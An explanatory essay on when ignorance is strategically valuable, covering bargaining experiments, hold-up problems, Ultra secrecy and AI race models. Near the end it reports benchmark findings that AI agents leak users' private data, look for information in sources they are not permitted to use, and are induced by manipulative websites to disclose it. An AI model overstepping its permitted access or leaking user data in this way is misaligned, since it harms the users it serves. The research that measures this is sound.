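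Information also does no harm when the players want exactly the same thing and play as well as they jointly can. They can agree to ignore it, and none of them has a reason to break the agreement. For instance, if Anna and Ben split their winnings equally, they should always name different colours, which gives them 25 each whether or not anyone has looked at the card. The same reasoning applies to the off-switch game when the human and the AI share the same payoffs.

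The condition about joint play is necessary because people with identical aims can still fail to coordinate. Two friends who usually meet at the better of two cafés might both go to the worse one after reading a review of it, because each expects the other to go there. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) set such failures aside in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* by ranking distributions of information according to the highest equilibrium payoff each makes possible.

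*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan et al., 2003) gives a more general condition. If the players, with better information, can reach a combination of payoffs that is best for all of them at once, then that combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The card game fails this condition because Anna's best outcome gives her 50 and Ben nothing, and Ben's is the reverse.

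They also prove a partial converse. If a range of possible payoffs has a suitable mathematical shape and no single combination in it is best for everyone, then some game with that range has a player who strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Information can still help both players in a particular game where their interests diverge. In the version of the card game where a lone right answer pays 3 and two right answers pay 2 each, the players disagree about the best outcome, yet both gain when Anna looks at the card openly.

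### Do people see the advantage of not knowing?

Jamison and Karlan (2005) report an early experiment in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*. They had 246 students in Durban, South Africa, bid against each other in pairs for an item that was worth about the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid her own bid. If two bidders know that they value the item equally, competition should push their bids up to that value and leave them no profit. In the first eight rounds, students who did not know their opponent's valuation bid less and earned about 1.18 rand more per round than students who knew it. Yet when asked which rules they preferred for the next eight rounds, 47 per cent of the students chose to have both valuations known.

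Those choices are weak evidence that people misunderstand the value of ignorance. The students had tried only one set of rules, and they tended to prefer it. The advantage of not knowing also disappeared in the second set of rounds, perhaps because students who had already seen both valuations remembered how close they were. Jamison and Karlan suggest that some students disliked facing unknown odds.

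*Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) tested the strategic reasoning more directly. The researchers showed pairs of people two games, only one of which they would play. Each person chose whether to find out for free which game it was, and their partner learned of this choice before play began. Osborne's game has a similar form, since its two states amount to two different games.

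Kandel and colleagues repeated this in three environments. In one, the players had common interests in both games. In another, their interests conflicted in both. In the last, they had common interests in one game and conflicting interests in the other. The researchers made some comparisons between the same people under different conditions and others between separate groups.

The participants recognised that declining information could lead their partner to play more cooperatively, and their tendency to decline it matched the predictions for rational players. The comparison between environments matters because people also turn down information out of indifference or to save effort. Those motives alone would give them no reason to decline more often in the games where ignorance helps strategically.

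When Anna could have peeked at the card, she has trouble proving that she didn't. The experiment also removed this problem, because the experimenters controlled the information and told each player whether the partner had chosen to learn which game they were playing.

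## Bargaining: not knowing as a way to hold firm

Someone who has not heard a demand cannot give in to it, so ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept much less. Both would rather agree on a price in between than lose the sale, and each would concede if sure the other would not. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly give up the freedom to concede. His buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

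Ignorance can have the same effect. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter in a place where certain wording makes an offer final. A letter binds its writer as soon as she signs it, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Two incompatible final offers would mean no sale, so each has to worry that the other's is already in the post. If one of them cannot receive letters, no letter can deter her from signing a final offer. The other person, knowing this, must accommodate her demand or lose the deal.

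If he does not know that she is out of reach, he may send a final offer of his own and expect her to yield. Both then lose, as in the game of Chicken when two drivers head towards each other and neither swerves.

Being out of reach also protects people from threats. A racketeer cannot extort protection money from someone he can never find. But the person has to be unreachable before the racketeer commits to the threat. If they leave town afterwards, the racketeer will carry out the threat even though they never heard it.

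Schelling (1980) gives more examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact with the crowd, to show that they aren't receiving any threats or promises. Children avoid a parent's warning glance, because a parent who knows they saw it has to punish them for ignoring it. A business that hands its customers' unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer has to hear their pleas.

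People can also give up their ability to concede while remaining fully informed. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, until the members would reject anything much below $2. The officials can then hear an offer of $1.60 but can no longer accept it.

### Dividing 100 points

The Nash demand game shows what a bargainer can gain by not hearing a demand. Clara and David have 100 points to divide, and each claims a whole number of them. Each gets what they claimed if the claims add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

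Suppose Clara claims first and David sees her claim before making his own. She can claim 99, which leaves him a choice between 1 point and nothing. If he cares only about his own points, he takes the 1.

If Clara knows that David will not see her claim, she cannot put him in this position, and the two are in effect making their claims at the same time. Any two claims that add up to 100 are then an equilibrium, including 99 and 1, so theory alone does not guarantee David a better deal. But an even split is the obvious outcome to expect, and David gains from not looking as long as he expects more than 1 point.

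Like Anna's blindfold in the card game, this works only if the other player can see it. If Clara cannot tell whether David will look, she will assume he will and claim 99.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran this game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Each person kept the same role for 15 rounds and was randomly matched with a partner each round. The second mover decided in advance whether to see the first mover's claim. In one group, the first mover learned of this decision before making a claim, and in another, the first mover did not.

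When the decision was visible, the share of second movers who declined to look rose from under 40 per cent in the first round to over 85 per cent by the end, averaging 71 per cent over all rounds. The average was only 18 per cent when the decision was hidden, and 11 per cent in a further group where second movers decided after the first mover had made a claim.

| Second mover's decision | First mover's average claim | Second mover's average claim | First mover earned | Second mover earned |
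|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, did not look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Visible, looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, did not look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden, looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers earned about 15 points more when they visibly declined to look at the first mover's claim. The gain came from avoiding failed deals. First movers earned about 46 points either way, although theory predicted that they would fall from 99 points to 50 and that second movers would gain at their expense. People who saw a greedy claim often chose to wreck the deal. In a comparison group where second movers always saw the claim, 22 per cent of those facing a claim of 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, and 70 per cent of those facing a claim of 80 asked for more than the remaining 20.

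Ignorance hurt both sides when first movers could not see it. First movers claimed about 60 points, second movers who had not looked claimed about half, and many deals failed. Second movers chose whether to look, so those who declined may have differed from the rest in other ways. This does not affect the comparison between visible and hidden decisions, which is between whole groups playing under different rules.

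The slow start suggests that many people did not see the advantage by reasoning alone. Poulsen and Roos found that the more people had earned by declining to look, the more likely they were to decline again.

### Ignorance as an excuse

A bargainer may also prefer not to know how an offer affects the other side. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 people in Cologne. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the chosen offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. One offer always paid the proposer €6, and the other paid the proposer somewhat less. In half the cases, the €6 offer was also the better one for the responder. In the other half, it paid the responder only €1, while the alternative split the money almost equally.

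The responder always knew which case applied. The figures below are all for the cases where the two players' interests conflicted.

When proposers knew this too, 9 out of 16 made the selfish offer, and 11 out of 16 responders would accept it. When proposers could not know, both figures rose to 15 out of 16. At those acceptance rates, the selfish offer was worth about €4.13 on average to an informed proposer and €5.63 to an ignorant one. With such small groups, however, the difference in acceptance was only weakly significant.

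The researchers then let proposers decide whether to find out, at no cost. About a quarter declined. When responders could see this decision, 40 per cent accepted the selfish offer from a proposer who had looked, and 58 per cent accepted it from one who had not. Only 12 responders faced a proposer who had not looked, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The 35 responders who faced an informed proposer provide somewhat better evidence: 14 accepted the selfish offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it from an ignorant proposer.

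Ignorance seemed to work best when nobody could tell whether it was deliberate. In another version, half of all attempts to find out failed, so an ignorant proposer might have tried to learn the facts. Acceptance was 68 per cent for ignorant proposers and 40 per cent for informed ones, a difference that was again only weakly significant. Finally, the researchers hid the proposer's decision about whether to find out. Responders could no longer treat ignorant proposers differently, and only 12 per cent of proposers stayed ignorant.

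Some proposers may have avoided the facts to spare themselves guilt. That motive should have been just as strong when responders could not see what they did, so the fall in avoidance from a quarter to 12 per cent suggests that other proposers had the responder's reaction in mind.

Conrads and Irlenbusch present their results as support for Schelling, but his argument does not depend on anyone caring about fairness. David accepts 1 point from Clara because he would otherwise get nothing. A responder with the same attitude would accept €1 from any proposer, whether or not the proposer was informed. In this experiment, ignorance helped proposers by making a selfish offer look less deliberate.

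### Investments and excuses from employees

Besides helping a party resist pressure, ignorance can help one that already has all the bargaining power, because that party may need someone else to trust it first. In what economists call the hold-up problem, a person will not make an investment that is useful only in dealing with one partner if they expect that partner to take all the benefit in later bargaining.

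Suppose a car maker values a part at 100 and makes its supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The supplier can produce the part for 60. If it spends 8 on new tools, its cost will fall to either 50 or 20, with equal probability. The tools save 25 on average, so they are well worth buying.

If the car maker can see the supplier's production cost, it will offer just enough to cover that cost. The supplier then can't recover the 8 it would spend on tools, so it does not buy them. The car maker pays 60 and gains 40, while the supplier gains nothing.

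Now suppose that the car maker cannot see the production cost. If it offers 20, the supplier will accept only half the time, which gives the car maker 40 on average. If it offers 50, the supplier will always accept and the car maker will gain 50, so it offers 50. The supplier makes 30 if the tools work well and nothing if they don't, an average of 15, or 7 after paying for the tools. It therefore buys them, and both firms are better off.

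The car maker benefits here from not knowing how well the tools worked, but it may not benefit from only not knowing whether the supplier bought them. Suppose the tools always lowered the cost to 35. If the car maker were sure the supplier had bought them, it would offer 35, so the supplier would not buy them. If it were sure the supplier had not, it would offer 60, so the supplier would buy them. In equilibrium, the supplier buys the tools some of the time, and the car maker sometimes offers too little and loses the deal. On average, the car maker gets 40 and the supplier gets nothing, the same as if the car maker could see everything.

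Jacques Crémer described a similar problem in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995). A principal, such as an employer, wants to threaten workers with dismissal if they fail, but may not want to carry out the threat if they know too much about why the workers failed.

Suppose half of all applicants are able. An able worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time if she works hard and 50 per cent if she doesn't. Other workers succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the employer listens to explanations and can tell who is able, he will keep an able worker even after she fails. She knows this, so the threat of dismissal gives her no reason to work hard.

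If the employer refuses to hear excuses, a failure counts against the worker. Even if able workers are lazy, only about 38 per cent of the workers who fail are able, compared with 50 per cent of new applicants, so the employer prefers to replace anyone who fails. An able worker can then cut her risk of losing the job from 50 to 10 per cent by working hard. But one in ten able, hard-working employees will still lose their jobs through bad luck, so the policy is worthwhile only if the extra effort matters more to the employer than these mistaken dismissals.

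### How much should a buyer know?

A customer who knows exactly what a product is worth to her can avoid bad purchases. But sellers who expect customers to be well informed may set a higher price and sell only to those who value the product most. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) worked out how much a buyer should know when a single seller sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. In their model, the seller knows what kind of information the buyer has but not what she learned from it.

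Suppose the product costs the seller nothing, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows only this, she will pay up to the average value of 0.5. The seller charges 0.5 and always makes a sale, so the buyer's expected gain is zero.

If she knows the exact value *v*, she buys whenever *v* is at least the price *p*, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at a price of 0.5. The price is the same as before, but she now buys only when the product is worth more than that. Her expected gain is

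∫ (*v* − 0.5) d*v*, from 0.5 to 1, = 1/8

The seller's average revenue falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Of that drop, 0.125 goes to no one, because half the time the buyer doesn't get a product they would have found useful.

The buyer can do better with less information. Suppose she learns only whether the value is above or below 0.62. If it is below, the product is worth 0.31 to her on average, and if it is above, 0.81. If the seller charges 0.81, he sells 38 per cent of the time and earns just under 0.31 on average. He earns slightly more by charging 0.31 and selling every time. The buyer then gains 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19 on average, which is more than the 1/8 she gains when she knows the value exactly.

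The best possible information takes this idea further. It gives the buyer an estimate somewhere between about 0.20 and 0.87, and the probability that the estimate is at least *p* is 0.2037/*p* for any price in that range. The seller's average revenue is therefore

*p* × 0.2037/*p* = 0.2037

whatever price in the range he chooses. He has no reason to charge more than the lowest price, so Roesler and Szentes assume that he charges 0.2037. The buyer always buys and gains about 0.30.

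| What the buyer knows | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether the value is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| The best partial information | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The exact value | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

No kind of information can push the price lower while the buyer still buys every time. For the seller to prefer a lower price, the buyer's estimates of the good's value would have to be more spread out. But each estimate is an average of possible true values, which limits how far apart the estimates can be.

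This information does not help the buyer decide what to buy, since she buys the product regardless of what she learns. About 20 per cent of the time, the product is worth less to her than she paid. She benefits from the information because a seller who charged more would risk losing the sale when her estimate was low.

Partial ignorance can also help a party to a contract. Kessler's *The value of ignorance* (1998) studies a person who can gather private information before someone offers her a contract. When the relevant fact can take only two values, she benefits from a chance of remaining uninformed. In equilibrium, she never chooses to be perfectly informed, even when a little more information would cost her nothing.

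People who supply information therefore have to consider whether the recipients will want it. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021) models people who can publicly commit not to look at information meant for them. Anyone who supplies information without allowing for this may get very different results from those they intended, even if they aim to make the recipients as well off as possible.

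### Peeking, contracts and third parties

In several of these cases, the ignorant party would gain by secretly finding out. Once the supplier has bought its tools, the car maker could raise its average gain from 50 to 65 by learning the production cost and offering exactly that. If the supplier expects this, it will not buy the tools, and the car maker will be back at 40. The car maker therefore needs a real barrier, such as an agreement that lets the supplier keep its accounts closed, rather than just a promise not to look.

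The same difficulty arises for the buyer who wants to know only a little. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) models a buyer who can secretly pay for any information about a product's value to her. As the cost of information falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium with free information that is worst for both buyer and seller. In the example above, one equilibrium with free information has the buyer learn the exact value and the seller charge 0.5. This gives the buyer 1/8, so the worst equilibrium gives her at most that. She loses the gain of 0.30 because the seller cannot see that she has left anything unlearned.

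A claim of ignorance is most believable when someone else controls the information, as the experimenters did in Copenhagen. Outside a laboratory, a third party can sometimes control it. Schelling observes that nobody can convincingly promise to forget something, but a mediator can compare two secret offers and announce only whether they are compatible. An employer can also send a negotiator without telling them its limit, so they cannot reveal it.

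People who can make binding commitments often don't need ignorance. David gets 50 points by visibly refusing to look at Clara's claim. He could get 99 by visibly binding himself to claim 99 before she chooses, since she would have to settle for 1. Not looking only removes Clara's advantage from going first, while a binding claim gives that advantage to David.

A contract would also serve the car maker better than ignorance. The car maker could agree on a price of 43 before the supplier buys the tools, and require delivery whatever the production cost. The supplier would then buy the tools, because with them it would break even on average (35 for production plus 8 for the tools), and without them it would lose 17. The car maker would gain 57 instead of 50. A slightly higher price would also leave the supplier with a profit.

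The firms can write such a contract only if they can describe the part in advance and a court will enforce the price. Even then, people can renegotiate. Schelling points out that the house seller could visit the third party who holds the buyer's $5,000 bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it. The seller can threaten to accept $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party does better by taking the money, so the bet protects the buyer only if the seller cannot reach the third party.

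Crémer's employer has a similar problem with a contract that requires him to dismiss anyone who fails. If he learns that a worker who failed is able, he will want to keep her and she will want to stay, so they will agree to cancel the contract. If he never hears her explanation, he has no reason to make an exception.

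## Secrets that others can extract or read from behaviour

In the bargaining cases, ignorance helped people because of how they would have used the facts. Knowing a secret can also hurt people who do not want to use or share it, because others may infer it from their behaviour or force them to reveal it.

### Secrets that show

In a 2013 American football game, the Denver Broncos were one yard from scoring against Dallas. Their quarterback, Peyton Manning, called a play in which he was supposed to hand the ball to a running back. He told none of his team-mates that he planned to keep it, and he ran in to score while the defenders crowded into the middle looking for the running back.

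In the Denver Broncos' *Manning Shows His Wheels*, Manning explains that not telling his linemen the run was fake was the only way to make them block as hard as they would for a real one. The harder they pushed, the more convincing the play looked to the defence. A lineman who knew the plan might have eased off or glanced the wrong way. The linemen also had little use for the information, since the trick does not need anyone to block for the quarterback.

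*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways true information can cause harm. Many involve harm to other people, as when someone publishes the genome of a deadly virus, but in a few the knower suffers. Bostrom uses the term "signalling hazard" for the risk that people's words or actions reveal some hidden quality of theirs. For example, serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, to protect their reputations. The football play also fits this type, though the hidden quality the linemen would have revealed was the knowledge itself.

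The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that self-deception evolved for a similar reason. A liar's face or voice may show that he knows the truth, so natural selection may have favoured people who hide some truths from themselves. A man selling a car with bad brakes will sound more sincere if he has persuaded himself that they are fine, but he will also keep driving an unsafe car. Manning avoided this problem because he knew the truth and other people did the convincing. In laboratory tests, people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which counts against Trivers's theory if those tests resemble ordinary life.

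An agent's decision to make a threat can also reveal what it knows. Bostrom imagines a nuclear power that threatens to start a crisis that might get out of hand. The threat is frightening as long as nobody knows how the crisis would end. But if the country knows how it would behave in a crisis, and its rival knows that it knows, the threat becomes weaker. A country that expected to launch its missiles would be less likely to risk a crisis, so the rival can take the threat as a sign that the country would not launch them. The rival then has less reason to give in.

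### Secrets that others demand

Knowing the code to a shop's safe puts a clerk at risk, because a robber could threaten him to get it. If everyone knows that the clerk does not have the code, a robber gains nothing by threatening him. A promise to keep the code secret would not protect him in the same way, because he would probably break the promise at gunpoint.

The clerk's ignorance deters the robber only if the robber is nearly sure of it. Suppose the safe holds $10,000, and the robber would give up $1,000 to avoid the extra time and risk of threatening the clerk. He will make the threat if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the clerk knows the code. The shop therefore needs a clear notice on the door saying that the clerk cannot open the safe, and probably a safe that only someone elsewhere can open. The clerk is in most danger if he does not know the code but the robber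 thinks he does, because he cannot reveal it even under threat.

Trickery is different because the clerk's ignorance protects the code whatever the trickster believes about him. If a caller pretends to be from head office and asks for the code, a clerk who doesn't know it cannot reveal it. In both cases the arrangement is inconvenient for the shop, since a manager has to come whenever the clerk needs something from the safe.

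Bostrom calls the clerk's problem a knowing-too-much hazard, in which having some information makes a person a target. His example is the death of Stalin's second wife in 1932. She had apparently killed herself, but officials blamed appendicitis. The people who had found her body were in grave danger, and the regime later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate, after a trial that was supposedly about something else. The regime wanted to stop its victims from telling others what they knew, whereas the robber wanted to learn it himself.

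The clerk also faces what Bostrom calls a commitment hazard, the risk that learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail is another example, because a blackmailer, like Schelling's racketeer, cannot coerce someone who never hears from him.

### Secrets that people give away by using them

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that Germany had enciphered with its Enigma machines. The Allies called intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers Ultra. If Germany had realised that the Allies were reading its messages, it could have made those ciphers secure again, so the Allies risked losing Ultra every time they used it.

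In an agreement with the British codebreakers, the US War Department (1943) accepted strict rules for using their intelligence, known as Ultra. Commanders could not attack a ship or land target they knew about from Ultra unless they had also sent out reconnaissance. A brief tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. Orders to lower units could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed. Officers could tell pilots only details that might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance, so a captured pilot had little to give away.

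*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), by a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, describes how this worked in practice. At times the Allies sank 40 to 60 per cent of the ships carrying supplies across the Mediterranean to North Africa. Before each attack, they sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would sight the ship and report it in a radio signal that the enemy could intercept. The crew did not know they had been sent there on purpose. Germany and Italy concluded that the Allies had 400 submarines in the area, when they had 25.

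The Allies needed a different cover story in the Atlantic, where they first used Ultra to steer convoys away from German submarines. Germany was sending out more and more submarines, but they were seeing fewer and fewer convoys. British pilots therefore had instructions to tell interrogators that Allied radar could find a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. When the Germans held an inquiry, they blamed the radar.

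Secrecy also limited what Britain could tell its allies. Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so anything Britain passed to Moscow might reach Berlin. Britain sent summaries anyway, but pretended they came from senior German officers with contacts in Switzerland.

Hinsley estimates that, even with these restrictions, Ultra shortened the war in Europe, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic by at least two years. Because the codebreakers were learning covertly, they could ignore any message without loss, so the need for secrecy made Ultra less valuable but never worse than ignorance. The clerk, however, can be worse off for knowing more, because the robber reacts to what he thinks the clerk knows.

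### How often to use a secret

*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models this restraint. In each round, one player chooses an action and the other tries to guess it, getting 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guesser secretly knows the action every time. His opponent thinks he is only guessing, but she keeps an estimate of how good he is and permanently stops playing if it rises above a certain limit.

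Suppose she starts by thinking that he will be right a quarter of the time, stops if her estimate rises above a half, and updates it by the formula

estimate = (1 + correct guesses) / (4 + rounds played)

Two correct guesses bring the estimate to 3/6, which is the limit. A third would bring it to 4/7, and she would leave. If he deliberately misses the third round, the estimate falls to 3/7, and he can safely guess correctly in the fourth. From then on, he can alternate between wrong and correct guesses for as long as he likes.

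Suppose also that a payoff in each round is worth 90 per cent as much to him as the same payoff one round earlier. Three correct guesses in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Guessing correctly in the first two rounds and then missing every other round, starting with the third, is worth about 5.74. He would get 10 if he could be right every time without arousing suspicion. Someone who really was guessing, and was right a quarter of the time, would get at most 2.5.

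An impatient player does better to take the third correct guess and be found out. Missing a round allows him two more correct guesses after it. If a payoff one round later is worth a fraction *d* of its value now, missing is worthwhile only if *d* + *d*² is greater than 1, which requires *d* to be above about 0.62. If the opponent's limit were a quarter instead of a half, the player would eventually have to miss three times for each correct guess, and he would keep the game going only if *d* were above about 0.82.

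Wang acknowledges that a real opponent would probably notice such a regular pattern of hits and misses. Stakes also vary in real life, so the guesser has a reason to miss when little is at stake and save his correct guesses for when they matter most. Manning similarly said he used his trick about once every five years, because defenders would prepare for it if he tried it in every game.

### Telling an agent less

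People who act through an agent can also protect a secret by not telling the agent. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and sends an agent to negotiate with a seller whose cost is 60. If the buyer and seller split the gain evenly, the price is 80 and the buyer gains 20. But if the agent lets slip that the good is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller can hold out for almost that much, and the buyer can lose almost all of the 20.

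If the buyer only tells the agent to pay at most 85, the agent cannot leak a higher figure, and the buyer gains at least 15 from any deal. But the agent has to turn down any price between 85 and 100. For instance, if the seller's cost is 90, an even split would give a price of 95 and a gain of 5 for the buyer, but the agent will walk away.

| What the agent knows | Seller's cost | Buyer's gain if nothing leaks | Buyer's gain if the agent leaks its limit |
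|---|---|---|---|
| The good is worth 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Pay at most 85 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| The good is worth 100 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Pay at most 85 | 90 | No deal | No deal |

The better instruction depends on how often the agent leaks. Suppose it leaks with probability *q*, and half of all sellers have a cost of 60 and half have a cost of 90. The buyer's average gain is 12.5(1 − *q*) with an agent that knows the true value, and 10 − 2.5*q* with one that knows only the cap. The cap is better if the agent leaks more than 25 per cent of the time. If one seller in five has the higher cost, the cap is better if the agent leaks more than about 8 per cent of the time.

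The seller also has to believe that the cap is final. A seller who suspects that the buyer would pay more can tell the agent to ask for a higher cap.

### AI agents with private data

AI agents that shop, book travel or answer email for people face the same problem, and they often have access to much more of the user's data. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) measured how often agents built on five models leaked private information. Without protection, the rate ranged from 33.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 58.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and averaged 46.8 per cent. Instructions to respect privacy lowered the average only to 43.0 per cent.

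Checking the agents' behaviour while they worked was much more effective. The average leak rate fell to 26.5 per cent with a check for personal identifiers, to 19.7 per cent with a check for data minimisation (the principle that an agent should use only the data its task requires), and to 17.8 per cent with a check that information was going somewhere appropriate to the setting it came from. Average helpfulness scores hardly changed, but in one task the check made the agent's message vaguer and vaguer until it no longer answered anything.

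If agents leaked price limits as often as these agents leaked private data, the cap of 85 would be worthwhile at the unprotected average of 46.8 per cent, even if half of all sellers had the higher cost. At 19.7 per cent, telling the agent the true value would be slightly better. The comparison is rough, because a seller who is trying to find out the limit may succeed more often than these rates suggest.

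*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected explicit identifiers and passwords far better than information about a person's circumstances and behaviour. A buyer's remark that she has to move house by Friday is the less protected kind of information, and leaking it could weaken her bargaining position as much as leaking her price limit. The test used only cases that had already made another agent leak, so it is a better guide to which kinds of information leak than to how often agents leak in ordinary use.

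Several tests of negotiating agents, including *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), give each agent its user's true limit. In one condition of *Used Car Salesbots?*, the seller also knows the buyer's limit, as it would after a leak. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instructs a buyer agent never to reveal its limit in a message, and also asks it to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from the seller's prices and language. A capable seller could likewise infer the buyer's limit from the buyer's offers and language, even if the buyer never states it.

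*Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a set-up that resembles Schelling's mediator. A verifier tells both agents that a mutually profitable price exists, without revealing either agent's limit to the other. A seller with a cost of 60 then learns only that the buyer would pay more than 60.

Other systems try to remove private data before the agent sees it. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's side and rates each item on a web page by how sensitive it is and how much the task requires it. A login code on the screen, for example, is sensitive and usually irrelevant to the task, so the agent should not see it. *Minim* assumes that cleaned-up data still leaks something.

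When several agents work together, filtering what they tell outsiders covers only some of the ways data can travel. *AgentLeak* (2026) points out that agents also pass information to one another through messages and shared memory, and that current systems do not protect these channels by default. An assistant arranging a medical appointment might pass the patient's whole record to a billing agent that needs only the insurance number.

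An agent can sometimes reach information that it isn't permitted to use. *GapLeak* (2026) finds that an agent that lacks something it needs for its task may look for it in sources it isn't permitted to use, and that a manipulative website can then induce it to disclose what it found. Instructing agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

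## Learning about a rival: races between AI developers and between AI agents

A buyer whose agent leaks her price limit loses because someone else has learned about her. Competitors can also lose by learning about each other. Two companies racing to build a dangerous technology may skip safety tests if they discover that the race is close. Two AI agents in a dispute may each gain by making an irrevocable threat before finding out what the other has done.

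### Safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

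A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and µ is 2. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 raises a team's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which adds about 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore gains it nothing, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

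If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will skimp on safety, because it would rarely win with full precautions and so has little to lose by dropping them. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other team's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and its rival could beat it with a safety just below 0.2. The leader prevents this by cutting its safety to 0.3, because its rival could then win only by taking no precautions. With these settings, the leader's safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is below 1 in three-quarters of races, and the average risk of disaster is about 42 per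 cent.

The teams themselves are worse off when they know more. Each expects a payoff of 0.50 if no capabilities are known, 0.33 if each team knows only its own, and 0.29 if all are public. But a team that secretly learned its own capability, while its rival stayed ignorant and took full precautions, would expect 0.52. As in the card game, learning secretly helps the learner, and the loss comes from each side responding to what the other knows.

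The table shows how the risk of disaster for two teams changes with enmity and the range of capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

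Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but in the last row public information is safer than private. In that row, when each team knows only its own capability, both always take less than full precautions, because full precautions are worthwhile only at a capability of 1.5 or more. When capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, full precautions are worthwhile for the leading team once it is 0.5 ahead. At that level of enmity, public information is more dangerous than private only when µ is above about 1.67.

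Both risks shrink as µ grows, but the risk with private information shrinks faster, because it leads to a disaster only if the winner is weak, and so only if every team is weak. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement. Extra teams usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row become 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

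Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers did not really know even their own team's capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

### When luck also matters

In this model, even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first one wins with probability

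exp(*m* *k*₁) / (exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 50 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 0, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which no state knows any capability, even its own, is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on *m*. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information is riskier when *m* is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. When *m* is close to 0, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so every state takes full precautions whatever it knows.

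Luck makes public information safer because two states that know they are close no longer expect a small edge to settle the race. States that know they are far apart have even less reason to take risks. With private information, a state never learns that it is far ahead or far behind, so its caution grows more slowly as *m* falls.

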